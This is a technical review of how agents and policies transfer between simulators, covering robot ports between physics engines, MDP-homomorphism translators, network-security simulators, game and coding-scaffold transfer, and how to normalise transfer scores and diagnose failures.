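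Training in all three simulators gave a success rate of about 56.4% in MuJoCo. The 52.8% improvement that the paper highlights is in percentage points, over training in Isaac Sim alone, the weakest of the three. The improvement over Isaac Gym alone is 6.4 points. Each success rate is consistent with 140 attempts, perhaps ten for each motion, in which case 6.4 points would be nine more successes. Adding a simulator did not always help. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave slightly worse results in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone.

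The researchers also compared this approach with domain randomisation on one motion. A policy trained in Isaac Gym with randomised parameters succeeded every time in Genesis but only 10% of the time in MuJoCo, so an evaluator who had tested it only in Genesis would have thought it robust. A policy trained in Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim together also succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, although with smaller tracking errors. Adding Genesis to the training raised the rate to 100%. With a single motion, it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from the variety of engines or from some feature of Genesis that mattered for this motion.

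### What PolySim's theorem assumes

The paper's theorem compares a mixture of simulators with each simulator alone. It starts from a bound like the one by Asadi and colleagues,

$$G \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L\,\Delta,$$

where $G$ is the largest difference between simulated and real return for any policy under consideration. $\Delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, and $L$ is how quickly a policy's real value changes with the state. The mixture picks a simulator at random at every step, with fixed probabilities, and uses its next state. If some mixture is closer to reality than every single simulator, its bound is tighter.

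That condition is an assumption, and it is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a foot slides exactly 10 mm in reality, 8 mm in one simulator and 12 mm in another. In an equal mixture of the two simulators, the foot slides 10 mm on average, but each outcome is still 2 mm off, so the mixture's Wasserstein distance from reality is 2 mm, the same as each simulator's. When the real outcome is certain, opposite errors do not cancel, and the mixture's distance is always the weighted average of the simulators' distances.

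A mixture can still have a smaller worst-case error if the simulators are wrong in different places. Suppose one is exact on hard floors and 4 mm off on soft ones, and the other is the reverse. Each has a worst-case error of 4 mm, while an equal mixture is 2 mm off on both floors. The paper does not measure whether real simulators complement each other like this.

The training also differs from the theorem's mixture, since each copy of the environment runs on one engine instead of switching at every step. In terms of a contextual Markov decision process, the engine is part of the context, and the policy learns to do well on average across contexts. This probably explains the results better than the theorem does, because a policy that has to work in several engines cannot rely on a quirk of one. The theorem concerns how accurately a mixture predicts a policy's return, not how well a policy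 trained on the mixture performs.

### A quadruped that needed stiffer joints

*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* moves a walking policy for the four-legged ANYmal C from Isaac Lab to MuJoCo. The researchers used the same physics rate (200 Hz) and action rate (50 Hz) in both simulators, and reordered the joints. Over 25 seconds, the robot walked steadily in both simulators with a similar gait.

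The robot's motion and contact forces differed considerably between Isaac Lab and MuJoCo. The typical (root-mean-square) difference in its position was 0.41 metres along one horizontal axis and 0.46 along the other, and it grew over time. Joint angles differed by 0.07 to 0.40 radians, with the largest differences in the joints that swing the legs forwards and back. The right front foot's peak force was about 400 newtons in Isaac Lab and 275 in MuJoCo. A score based only on whether the robot stayed up would not have shown these differences.

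However, the policy did not work in MuJoCo as it was. The researchers raised the joint stiffness from 40 to 100 to prevent what they call "catastrophic instability", and smoothed the actions with

$$a_t = 0.2\,\pi(s_t) + 0.8\,a_{t-1}.$$

When the policy's output changes suddenly, this filter passes on only 67% of the change within five actions, or 0.1 seconds. The robot in MuJoCo therefore had stiffer joints and slower commands than the one in Isaac Lab, so the known parameters were not equal by the criterion above. This mismatch, rather than the engines, may partly explain the differences in force and joint angle.

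NVIDIA's guide to the same kind of move suggests multiplying the gains by 0.3 if the robot is unstable, while these researchers multiplied the stiffness by 2.5. Evidently, one robot can need the opposite correction from another. Their result is good evidence that the policy can walk in MuJoCo with some help, but it doesn't show that the original system transfers zero-shot.

### A humanoid with different feet

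Sonic is an NVIDIA system for training humanoid robots to follow recorded human movements. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, by Claude Opus (an AI model made by Anthropic), Chekuri and colleagues, describes adapting it to another humanoid. They trained a policy in Isaac Lab for about 16,000 iterations and tested it in MuJoCo along the way. The MuJoCo results looked acceptable at around 2,000 iterations, then got steadily worse until the policy failed completely, even as it improved in Isaac Lab.

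The two simulators used different models of the robot, so this result may not show that the policy learned to depend on its training simulator. Each foot was a single mesh in Isaac Lab but a cluster of small spheres in MuJoCo, which touches the floor at different points. The manufacturer had supplied three versions of the robot's description, and the team had picked two that did not match.

The team first tried softening MuJoCo's contacts, without success. They then copied features of the MuJoCo setup into Isaac Lab one at a time. The table shows the average share of each motion that the policy completed in Isaac Lab.

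| Change in Isaac Lab | After 2,000 iterations | After 6,000 | After 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Extra joint friction | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Different motor control, with stiffer ankles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sphere feet | 41% | 66% | 49% |
| All three | 66% | 71% | 63% |

The sphere feet caused a large drop even without a change of engine. They do not fully explain the decline in MuJoCo, though, because with sphere feet in the original engine, the policy did worst after 2,000 iterations.

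The team later found that most of the remaining gap came from an error in the observations. The policy received the six numbers describing its desired heading in the wrong order. Correcting the order, without retraining, let the 16,000-iteration policy stay up for 12.24 seconds on one walking motion, up from 2.22. The error may also help explain why training made things worse, since a policy that follows its heading input more closely is also more affected by errors in that input.

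Across a range of starting positions, the robot stayed up for an average of 2.43 seconds with the original setup and 5.48 seconds with corrected observations. After the team retrained the policy with matching feet, the robot reached the test's 30-second limit. PhysX and MuJoCo still computed contact differently, but that difference was no longer enough to make the robot fall.

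## Translators and shared interfaces

When two simulators describe the same robot in the same terms, an evaluator can move an agent between them by reordering joints and converting units. Simulators such as XLand and its grid-world version, XLand-MiniGrid, do not share terms in this way, so the evaluator has to write a more complex translator to move an agent between simulators like these. Alternatively, the evaluator can start with an agent whose interface already fits many simulators, such as one that watches a screen and presses keys.

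### Two maps, and when they lose nothing

A translator consists of two maps. The first, $\phi$, turns an observation from the second simulator into the form that the training simulator uses. The second, $\psi$, turns the agent's action into a command for the second simulator. If $o$ is the observation and $\pi$ is the frozen policy, the command is

$$b = \psi\big(\pi(\phi(o)),\, o\big).$$

The map $\psi$ needs the observation as well as the action, because the right command can depend on the situation. An agent that chooses "go east" may have to turn first, depending on which way it faces.

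In 2001 the computer scientists Ravindran and Barto worked out when such maps preserve a task exactly. They called the relation an MDP homomorphism, and *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) restates their definition. Let $f$ map each state of the second simulator to a state of the training simulator, and let $g_s$ map the commands available in state $s$ to the training simulator's actions. Every training state and action must have at least one counterpart. With subscript 1 for the training simulator and 2 for the second one, the conditions are

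$$R_2(s,b) = R_1\big(f(s), g_s(b)\big),$$

$$\sum_{s'\,:\,f(s')=x'} T_2(s' \mid s,b) = T_1\big(x' \mid f(s), g_s(b)\big).$$

The first condition means that matching actions earn the same reward. The second means that, for each training state $x'$, the probabilities of all the next states in the second simulator that correspond to $x'$ add up to the probability of reaching $x'$ in the training simulator. For example, the second simulator might track the weather even though the weather affects nothing. Then $f$ drops the weather, so it maps the sunny and rainy versions of a state to the same training state.

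In a translator, $\phi$ computes $f$, and $\psi$ inverts $g_s$ by picking any command that $g_s$ maps to the agent's action. In matching states, the two simulators then give the same reward for the first action and lead to each training state with the same probability. The same holds for every later action, so any policy has the same expected return in both. It also follows that the best policy in the training simulator, run through the translator, is the best possible policy in the second one.

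The conditions almost never hold in practice, because they require the two simulators to have exactly the same dynamics. This isn't a problem for an evaluator, since identical dynamics would leave nothing to test. A more realistic aim is a translator that would be exact if the dynamics agreed, so that any drop in the score comes from differences in the dynamics.

Even that often can't be achieved, because the conditions concern states and $\phi$ receives only an observation, which may leave out something the agent needs. *Low-Dimensional State and Action Representation Learning with MDP Homomorphism Metrics* (2021) avoids this problem by assuming that each observation contains everything needed to predict the next one.

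The direction of the move also matters. A homomorphism collapses distinctions that are redundant for control, as *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains. It can merge states but not split them, so the second simulator may contain more detail than the training simulator, but not less. Some researchers look for maps that meet the conditions approximately, as in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020). An approximate translator can still be useful, but its errors affect the agent's score.

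### Ten moves, thirty steps

Timing can break a translation even on a simple grid. In the training simulator, an agent moves one square north, east, south or west per step. In the second simulator, the agent has a heading and can only turn right by 90 degrees or step forward. The map $\phi$ drops the heading. The map $\psi$ turns the agent until it faces the chosen direction and then steps it forward, so a single move can take up to four commands.

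The agent starts out facing north, and its goal is five squares east and five squares north. In the training simulator, all 252 shortest routes take ten moves, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them. In the second simulator, some of these routes are better than others.

| Route | Steps in the training simulator | Steps in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Five north, then five east | 10 | 11 |
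| Five east, then five north | 10 | 14 |
| East and north in turn | 10 | 30 |

On the alternating route, each move east needs one turn and each move north needs three. If both simulators stop an episode after 20 steps, the agent completes only seven of its ten moves and scores zero, even though all its decisions were correct.

The homomorphism fails because a turn uses up a time step and leaves the agent on the same square, which no compass move does in open space. In 2003 Ravindran and Barto extended their theory to actions that take different amounts of time, which suggests a fix. The translator treats the turns and the step forward as one action and queries the policy for its next move only when they are finished. The scorer then counts compass moves instead of time steps, for both the discount and the time limit. Twenty moves can take up to 80 time steps in the second simulator.

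This repair works only if nothing else happens in the meantime. If a guard patrols the grid and moves once per step, the guard gets up to four moves for each of the agent's, and changing the time limit won't fix that. Whether the delay should count against the agent depends on where people will use it, since a real robot that has to turn before it drives off needs the extra time.

Moving an agent the other way, from the turning simulator to the compass one, requires a translator with a memory. The compass simulator has no heading, so the translator has to set an initial one, update it whenever the agent turns, and add it to every observation.

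Step limits cause similar trouble for coding agents. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests SWE-agent-LM-32B, a language model fine-tuned for software work, on writing a missing method in a large code base. When the model received the relevant file directly, it scored 66.57. When it worked as an agent that had to find the file itself, it scored 39.62 with a limit of ten steps and 63.51 with a limit of 75. An evaluator who tried only the ten-step version might conclude that the model writes much worse code as an agent, even though most of the difference came from the step limit.

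### Four network-security simulators

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, built both maps for simulators in which an agent attacks a computer network. They trained policies in CyberWheel and measured win rates in NetSecGame, whose observations and actions are fairly close to CyberWheel's, and in CyberBattleSim, which is much less similar. They also compared behaviour in a fourth simulator, NASim.

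Their hand-written maps use a shared description based on the kill chain, the usual sequence of stages in an attack, from finding machines to extracting data. The map $\phi$ fills in a fixed-length list that records, for each machine, how far the attack has progressed, whether the attacker can reach the machine and whether it is the target. The agent chooses a machine to advance to the next stage, and $\psi$ looks up the second simulator's command for that stage.

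Even after this conversion, typical values differ between simulators, for instance because their networks differ in size. So the researchers added an encoder, a small neural network that compresses the converted observations. They trained it on observations that a random policy had collected in both simulators. Training rewarded the encoder for three things:

- making it hard for another network to tell which simulator an observation came from
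- keeping enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the observation
- bringing the average outputs for the two simulators closer together

The encoder received no rewards from the second simulator and no examples of good play there.

| Set-up | CyberWheel (training) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| No alignment: lists padded to the same length | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
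| Hand-written maps | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Hand-written maps and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

The training scores are for the policies used in the NetSecGame test. They differ so much because each set-up had its own policy, so the table compares whole systems rather than three translators for the same agent.

On NetSecGame, hand-written maps helped a great deal, but the encoder didn't help. Adding the encoder lowered the NetSecGame score by 2.2 points and the training score by 38.6, so the gap between the two narrowed from 51.7 points to 15.3 only because the agent did worse in the training simulator. Saika and colleagues take the narrower gap as a sign that the encoder found a representation that holds in both simulators.

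The result on CyberBattleSim looks much more impressive. The agent with the encoder won all 20 episodes, and the one without it won none. Twenty episodes on one kind of network is a small sample (an agent with a true win rate of 86% would win all 20 about one time in 20), but the difference between the two agents is too large to be luck.

It is less clear that hand-written maps would fail in general. The conversion in this test reshaped CyberBattleSim's raw observations into a list of the right length, 512 numbers, but the same position meant different things in the two simulators. The policy did nothing and took over no machines, whereas the random policy took over an average of 2.6 of the required eight. A more careful $\phi$ might have done better without any encoder.

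The encoder had also received observations from the second simulator before the test. The policy had no training there, so the transfer was zero-shot for the policy but not for the whole system.

### The translator is part of what the test measures

The second simulator receives commands only from $\psi$, so the score measures the policy and the translator together. A translator can make a good agent fail, as happened in CyberBattleSim, or make a bad agent pass. In the grid, a $\psi$ that ignored the agent and walked straight to the goal would give every agent a perfect score. A programmer wouldn't write that on purpose, but might well add a rule that walks around a wall when the agent tries to go through it. Agents that cannot find their way around walls would then pass too.

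For one stage of the attack, the CyberBattleSim translator $\psi$ cycles through all the vulnerabilities, so the translator does the searching instead of the agent. The random policy apparently chose from the simulator's own commands, without this help. A better baseline would send random choices through the same translator, because the difference between its score and the agent's would show how much the agent contributes.

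A trained translator is harder to judge than a set of fixed rules because nobody can tell what it does by reading it. Also, the more data from the second simulator it is trained on, the closer the test comes to ordinary training in that simulator. The evaluator should at least report what data the translator was trained on, and should freeze the translator before the first scored episode.

### Pixels, keyboard and mouse

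People play most computer games with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, so an agent that uses the same equipment can start a new game without a translator. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that receives video frames and returns key presses, clicks and mouse movements. The researchers built it by fine-tuning one of Google's Gemini models on seven commercial games and three research simulators.

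The researchers then tested SIMA 2, without further training, in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of Minecraft task from a benchmark called MineDojo. SIMA 2 completed Minecraft tasks of 26 kinds, while its predecessor completed tasks of two. To find out how hard the tests were, the researchers recruited people who had played other video games but not these. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of the Minecraft ones. A low score in an unfamiliar game is therefore weak evidence against an agent unless there is a human score to compare it with.

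A shared interface guarantees only that the agent can run. The same key may open a map in one game and throw a grenade in another. *Game-TARS* (2025), which trained an agent on more than 500 games, reports that the model might press the space bar to jump, as it had learned to do, even when its instructions gave the up arrow as the jump key. The researchers reduced this by randomly swapping the keys in recorded games during training and stating the new keys in the prompt, so that the model had to use the prompt to choose the right key.

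Mouse movements cause a subtler problem, since the same movement can turn the camera by very different amounts depending on the game and its settings. An agent can't tell the sensitivity from a single image, so it has to move the mouse, see what happens and adjust. Game-TARS was trained with randomly rescaled mouse movements to teach it to do this. *D2E* (2025) found a similar effect in a model that watches recordings and infers which keys and mouse movements produced them. On *Battlefield 6*, which was not in its training data, the model identified key presses with 63% accuracy. Its estimates of the size of mouse movements improved significantly when it was given a short stretch of earlier play.

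Game-TARS also played web games, the shooter Doom and a simple 3D simulator that it had not trained on. In most of the web games, it came close to human newcomers or beat them. The researchers paused these games while the model computed its next action, so its slowness did not lower its scores. They also reported the best of five runs, and an agent that clears a level 30% of the time has an 83% chance of clearing it at least once in five attempts. The human scores were also the best from a group of at least four players, which makes the comparison fairer, but best scores are weak evidence of how reliably the model or the humans would play.

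How much an agent is told about the controls can matter more than the game. In *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (2026), the language model Claude 3.7 completed no turns and gained no technologies in a strategy game when it played without object descriptions, action templates or goals. The paper's own agent, designed to discover these things by exploring, reached 113 turns and 15 technologies under the same conditions. Two evaluators using the same game and agent can therefore get very different scores if only one of them supplies this information.

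### Text and tool calls

Language-model agents read and write text, which makes them even easier to move. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning in one text environment and tested them in four others. The five environments are WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft), ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and BabyAI (the grid world with written instructions). The table gives the scores of their larger model, which has 7 billion parameters.

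| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Some of this transfer has an obvious explanation. For example, an agent that has learned to write good search queries in SearchQA can use that skill to find products in WebShop.

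The largest drop is in WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. WebShop does not provide one, much as one simulator may lack a variable that another reports. But the same training raised the WebShop score of their smaller model from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot fully explain the drop.

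Environments also differ in how they respond to mistakes. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent used to more informative feedback cannot tell whether it has misspelled a command, named an object that isn't there or tried something impossible. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason skills learned in other environments transfer poorly to ALFWorld.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found more harm than benefit when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was trained in one environment and tested in another. Training in WebShop lowered the model's success rate in ALFWorld from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training in ALFWorld lowered its rate in WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas in the table above the same move brought a gain of almost six points. The two studies used different models and may not have scored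 WebShop in the same way. The Llama model had also needed brief training in WebShop to reach 34.4%, so some of its loss there was forgetting, not failed transfer.

Most of these experiments change the task along with the simulator, so they reveal little about whether an agent relies on one simulator's quirks. The closest thing to a second simulator in the Meta study is SciWorld, where the agent handles objects much as in ALFWorld, but in a laboratory and with more commands. Training in ALFWorld raised the model's success rate in ALFWorld by 60.6 points but lowered its rate in SciWorld from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training in WebShop or in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, lowered the SciWorld rate less, to 13.8% and 13.0% respectively. So what the model learned about handling objects in ALFWorld seems to have been specific to ALFWorld.

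### Changing only the scaffold

Coding agents allow a cleaner comparison because the scaffold can be changed while the task and the scorer stay the same. The scaffold is the program that gives the language model a prompt and tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Switching to another scaffold changes the model's observations and action interface.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) ran the same models in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Three of the models were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B.

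| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

SWE-Lego was trained on recordings made in OpenHands. In OpenCode it solved fewer problems than the model it started from, because it wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not read, and most of its attempts contained no usable action. A translator that rewrote the calls might have recovered much of the loss. Thangarajah and colleagues built a similar layer that converts messages so that a scaffold can work with a model it was not designed for.

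They conclude that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the original model's scores vary by fewer points. This is less convincing in relative terms, since the original model lost 72% of its score going from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, more than any of the three fine-tuned models. Part of the drop may be because mini-swe-agent, a minimal program of about 100 lines, is harder for these models to use.

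Training in several scaffolds seems to help, much as training in several physics engines helped PolySim's humanoid. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the model across multiple scaffolds and then compared eight configurations. Scores ranged from 65.5% to 74.2% on one coding benchmark and from 84.1% to 90.6% on another. Several of the scaffolds had also appeared in training, though, so the results are stronger evidence that one model can work well in many scaffolds than that it can transfer to new ones.

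Since the scaffold affects the score this much, comparing raw scores across scaffolds can be misleading. *EviCraft* (2026), which ran one model in several Minecraft set-ups, warns that its absolute scores are not comparable for this reason. The effect it studied still pointed in the same direction in every world, regardless of set-up. Comparisons within each scaffold may therefore be reliable even when raw scores are not comparable across scaffolds.

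### What a pretrained model has already seen

A policy that starts from random weights and trains only in MuJoCo learns nothing about PyBullet, but a pretrained model may have learned a lot about the second environment before it acts there. Its training data includes game guides, forum posts and source code, possibly including the code of the simulator in the test. When researchers describe an environment as unseen, they usually mean that the agent did not practise there, not that its training data contained nothing about it.

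The SIMA 2 researchers chose their two games with this in mind. They used Minecraft, which is widely discussed online, to test whether the agent could use Gemini's existing knowledge. They chose ASKA because it was recent. But ASKA had been on sale since June 2024, about a year and a half before the paper appeared, so Gemini's training data may have included some material about it.

Two Gemini models that relied on their existing knowledge, without training on gameplay, succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments, even after the researchers had put considerable effort into the prompts. The paper gives no such figure for Minecraft, so it is hard to say how much of SIMA 2's success there came from its training in other games and how much from what Gemini already knew about Minecraft.

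The Meta study suggests how much earlier exposure to an environment can matter. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second version of the Llama model that had first been trained on example runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, but not Sokoban. After training in Sokoban, the original version's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the second version's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The pattern reversed in Sokoban, the one environment missing from the examples. Training in WebShop left the original version's Sokoban score almost unchanged, at 12.8%, but cut the second version's from 14.1% to 9.0%. The second version would therefore look like the better generaliser if tested only in WebShop, but the worse one if tested only in Sokoban.

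Evaluators can reduce the effect of the model's existing knowledge by testing it in the second environment both before and after agent training, so that this knowledge counts towards both scores. They can also rename objects and commands, which makes memorised instructions less useful, or build a new environment and keep it private. In a similar test, the SIMA 2 researchers placed their agent in new worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds on request. They found that the agent could navigate photorealistic streets and landscapes, but they reported only examples, not success rates.

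A test does not always need to remove an agent's prior knowledge. If the agent will work with software that has thousands of pages of public documentation, having read them is part of its ability, and a test in an equally well-documented program is fair. But the same score would poorly predict how the agent will do with a company's internal software that has no public documentation.

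## Scoring the transfer and finding the cause of a failure

If an agent earns 130 points in a second simulator, the evaluator can't tell how well it transferred without also knowing what a random policy earns there and what an agent earns after training there. The evaluator combines these three numbers into one score. If the score is low, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent, the translator or the second simulator caused the failure.

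### The train-by-test table and the normalised score

Transfer results usually go into a table with a row for each training simulator and a column for each test simulator. The example below comes from *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, an early study by Aaqib Mohammed and Matias Valdenegro-Toro. The agents trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm) to balance a pole on a moving cart. The maximum score was 200.

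| Trained in | Score in Bullet | Score in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 152.75 | 2.39 |
| MuJoCo | 130.22 | 199.49 |

The native scores are 152.75 and 199.49. It is tempting to read along a row, because a row follows the same agents from one simulator to the other. But one simulator may be easier or pay more generously, and a row mixes that difference with the effect of the move. A column compares agents under the same conditions, so the normalised score uses only numbers from the second simulator:

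$$T = \frac{J_2(\pi_1) - J_2(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J_2(\pi_2) - J_2(\pi_{\text{random}})}.$$

Here $J_2$ is the average return in the second simulator, $\pi_1$ is the transferred policy and $\pi_2$ is a native one. A score of 0 means the transferred agent does no better than random play, and 1 means it does as well as a native agent. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The study gives no scores for random play, but 5 points is a reasonable guess for this task. With that guess, the move from MuJoCo to Bullet scores (130.22 − 5)/(152.75 − 5), or about 0.85. The opposite move scores (2.39 − 5)/(199.49 − 5), or about −0.01, which is effectively 0.

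The formula also cancels out some differences in how simulators assign rewards. If the second simulator multiplied every reward by ten, or added 50 points to every episode, $T$ would stay the same. A bonus for each step survived does not cancel out, because better agents usually survive longer.

Reading along the row can make a poor transfer look good. On Ant, the four-legged running task, agents trained in MuJoCo with an algorithm called TD3 averaged 600 points there and 345 in Bullet. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro count this, around 60% of the MuJoCo reward, as successful generalisation. But agents trained in Bullet averaged 2,012 there, so the transferred agents earned only 17% of that score. Even 17% may overstate the transfer, since Ant usually rewards the robot for staying upright. If random play earned 300 points in Bullet, $T$ would be 0.03.

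### From MuJoCo to Bullet and back

The five tasks in the study were CartPole, the similar inverted pendulum (in the table above), a version of the pendulum with two linked poles, a two-legged runner called Half Cheetah, and Ant. For every combination of task, algorithm and engine, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained 100 agents from different random seeds. They ran each agent 100 times in every version of its task, so each average covers 10,000 episodes.

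The next table gives normalised scores for the two pendulum tasks, assuming that random play earns 5 points with one pole and 50 with two. DDPG is another training algorithm.

| Task | Algorithm | MuJoCo to Bullet | Bullet to MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | SAC | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| One pole | TD3 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| One pole | DDPG | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Two poles | PPO | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Two poles | DDPG | 0.24 | 0.04 |

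The direction of the transfer matters a lot here, as it did for PolySim's humanoid. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from, but they compared it only with Bullet. CartPole was the only task with three versions, and none of them used MuJoCo.

The results for two poles do not fit very well with the paper's other conclusion, that transfer does not depend on the algorithm. PPO and DDPG agents both did well in MuJoCo, averaging over 1,700 points, but the PPO agents kept far more of their performance in Bullet.

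The asymmetry may also arise because the one-pole task is easier in Bullet. DDPG agents trained in MuJoCo averaged only 17 points there, so most had not learned the task, yet they averaged 105 in Bullet. If agents with so little skill can earn 105 points, random play in Bullet may earn well over 5. If it earned 60, for example, SAC's score for the move from MuJoCo would fall from 0.85 to 0.76, and DDPG's from 0.59 to 0.39. Measuring the random policy would have taken a few minutes.

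### When the native agent is weak

The denominator of $T$ is based on the assumption that native agents show what is achievable. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro wanted to compare transfer rather than find the best agent, so they did not tune their algorithms, and some of their native agents performed poorly.

In CartPole, for instance, PPO and DQN (an older algorithm) did about equally well when agents trained in ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine) were moved to OpenAI Gym's version, averaging 118 and 117 points. With random play at 20 points, their normalised scores are 0.57 and 0.91. DQN's score is much higher only because native DQN agents averaged 126 points in Gym, compared with 193 for native PPO agents.

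A weak native score also makes $T$ very sensitive to the random baseline. When DDPG with one pole was moved from Bullet to MuJoCo, its transferred score was 5.97 and the native score was 17.32. $T$ is then 0.26 if random play earns 2 points and −0.55 if it earns 10. The same change in the baseline moves SAC's $T$ of 0.85 by only about 0.01.

The formula fails on Half Cheetah. The task rewards forward speed and penalises effort, so a robot that stands still scores about zero. Agents trained in MuJoCo with VPG, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, averaged −1,004 there, and those transferred from Bullet averaged −1,794. If random play scores −300, both groups did worse than random play, and the transferred agents did worse than the native ones. Yet the normalised score is 2.1, which would normally mean that the transferred agents were twice as good as the native ones.

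An evaluator can avoid most of this by reporting the three raw numbers next to $T$, and by leaving $T$ out when the native agent barely beats random play. It also helps to use the best score that any available agent reaches in the second simulator as the reference. TD3 agents averaged 182 in Bullet with one pole, and using that average as the reference lowers SAC's 0.85 to 0.71.

### A hundred agents, two outcomes

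An average can hide that some agents transfer and others do not. Of the 100 DQN agents that moved from ODE to Gym, around 50 reached about 200 points, the maximum. Since the average was 117, the rest must have averaged around 35. The average is fairly precise, with a standard error of only about 8 points, but hardly any agent scored near it. A team that trained and moved only one agent could have seen a perfect result or a complete failure.

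Some of those DQN agents may have failed in Gym because they had never learned the task in ODE, where their scores varied just as widely. This can't explain the PPO results. The PPO agents trained in ODE averaged 195 there with a standard deviation of 10, so nearly all of them had mastered the task, but in Gym they averaged 118 with a standard deviation of 66. Agents that performed almost identically in ODE therefore performed very differently in Gym, as expected from the argument for using a second simulator.

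An evaluator should therefore train several agents and publish each one's score in both simulators. A plot with one point per agent separates agents that never learned the task from those that learned it but failed in the new simulator. When the results split into two groups, the share of agents that reach a useful threshold, such as $T = 0.8$, is also easier to interpret than the mean.

### Different physics or mismatched inputs?

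Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think the failures most likely come from how each engine implements the dynamics. This seems doubtful for a pole on a cart, which has two joints and involves no contact. Simulators tend to give closely matching results for jointed machines, as they did for the forestry crane.

The score of 2.39 is also suspicious. Agents earn one point per step, so those trained in Bullet dropped the pole after two or three steps in MuJoCo, probably faster than random play would. They did so consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.36 across the 100 agents. Slightly different physics should make a good policy wobble or drift before it fails. Dropping the pole at once suggests that the agents pushed the wrong way or much too hard.

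The interface can't be completely scrambled, because agents trained in MuJoCo did reasonably well in Bullet. A difference in force could explain both results. If the same command pushes the cart several times harder in MuJoCo, a policy trained in Bullet would overshoot immediately there. A policy trained in MuJoCo would push too gently in Bullet, but might still keep the pole up for a while. Gym lists an action range of −3 to 3 for the MuJoCo version of *Inverted Pendulum*, and a copy in another engine may use a different range or scale. This is a guess, but the step-response check would show whether it is right.

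Other people have moved such policies successfully. Norite-dev asked on MuJoCo's discussion forum, in *Unity trained onnx model behaves a bit wrong when infer with onnxruntime*, about a policy that misbehaved after it was moved out of Unity. Someone replied that policies for this task can "definitely transfer in either directions", and that the main difficulty had been matching the observations, including their order.

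Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected Ant agents trained in Bullet to fail in MuJoCo, because most of the input variables in their Bullet version were dummies. They may have used the environment discussed in the GitHub thread *AntMuJoCoEnv-v0 contains many unnecessary states*. There, the developer of several PyBullet copies of MuJoCo tasks explains having added zeros as placeholders to make the observations as long as MuJoCo's. The developer intended to fill in the real values later but could not find out what they were.

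TD3 agents trained in Bullet averaged −1,407 in MuJoCo, where agents trained there averaged 600. Real contact forces in the extra entries could explain this. But a commenter in the same discussion points out that those entries were also zero in MuJoCo 2.0, so if the study used that version, the failure needs another explanation. Setting the entries to zero in MuJoCo and rerunning the agents would show whether they caused the failure. The study reports no such check, so its low scores are not good evidence about physics.

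### A diagnostic order

When a transferred agent fails, the evaluator can work through five steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Check the interface.** Compare the observations with both simulators in the same state, then compare their responses to the same actions. An error here makes every later result hard to interpret.
2. **Train a native agent.** It should use the same translator as the transferred agent. If it succeeds, the task is solvable in the second simulator and the scorer can recognise success.
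3. **Run a scripted controller in both simulators.** This is a short hand-written rule, such as pushing the cart in proportion to how far and how fast the pole is leaning.
4. **Restore one difference at a time.** Set friction, delay or another property of the second simulator back to its training value and run the agent again.
5. **Watch the failures.** Record a sample of failed episodes and sort them by cause.

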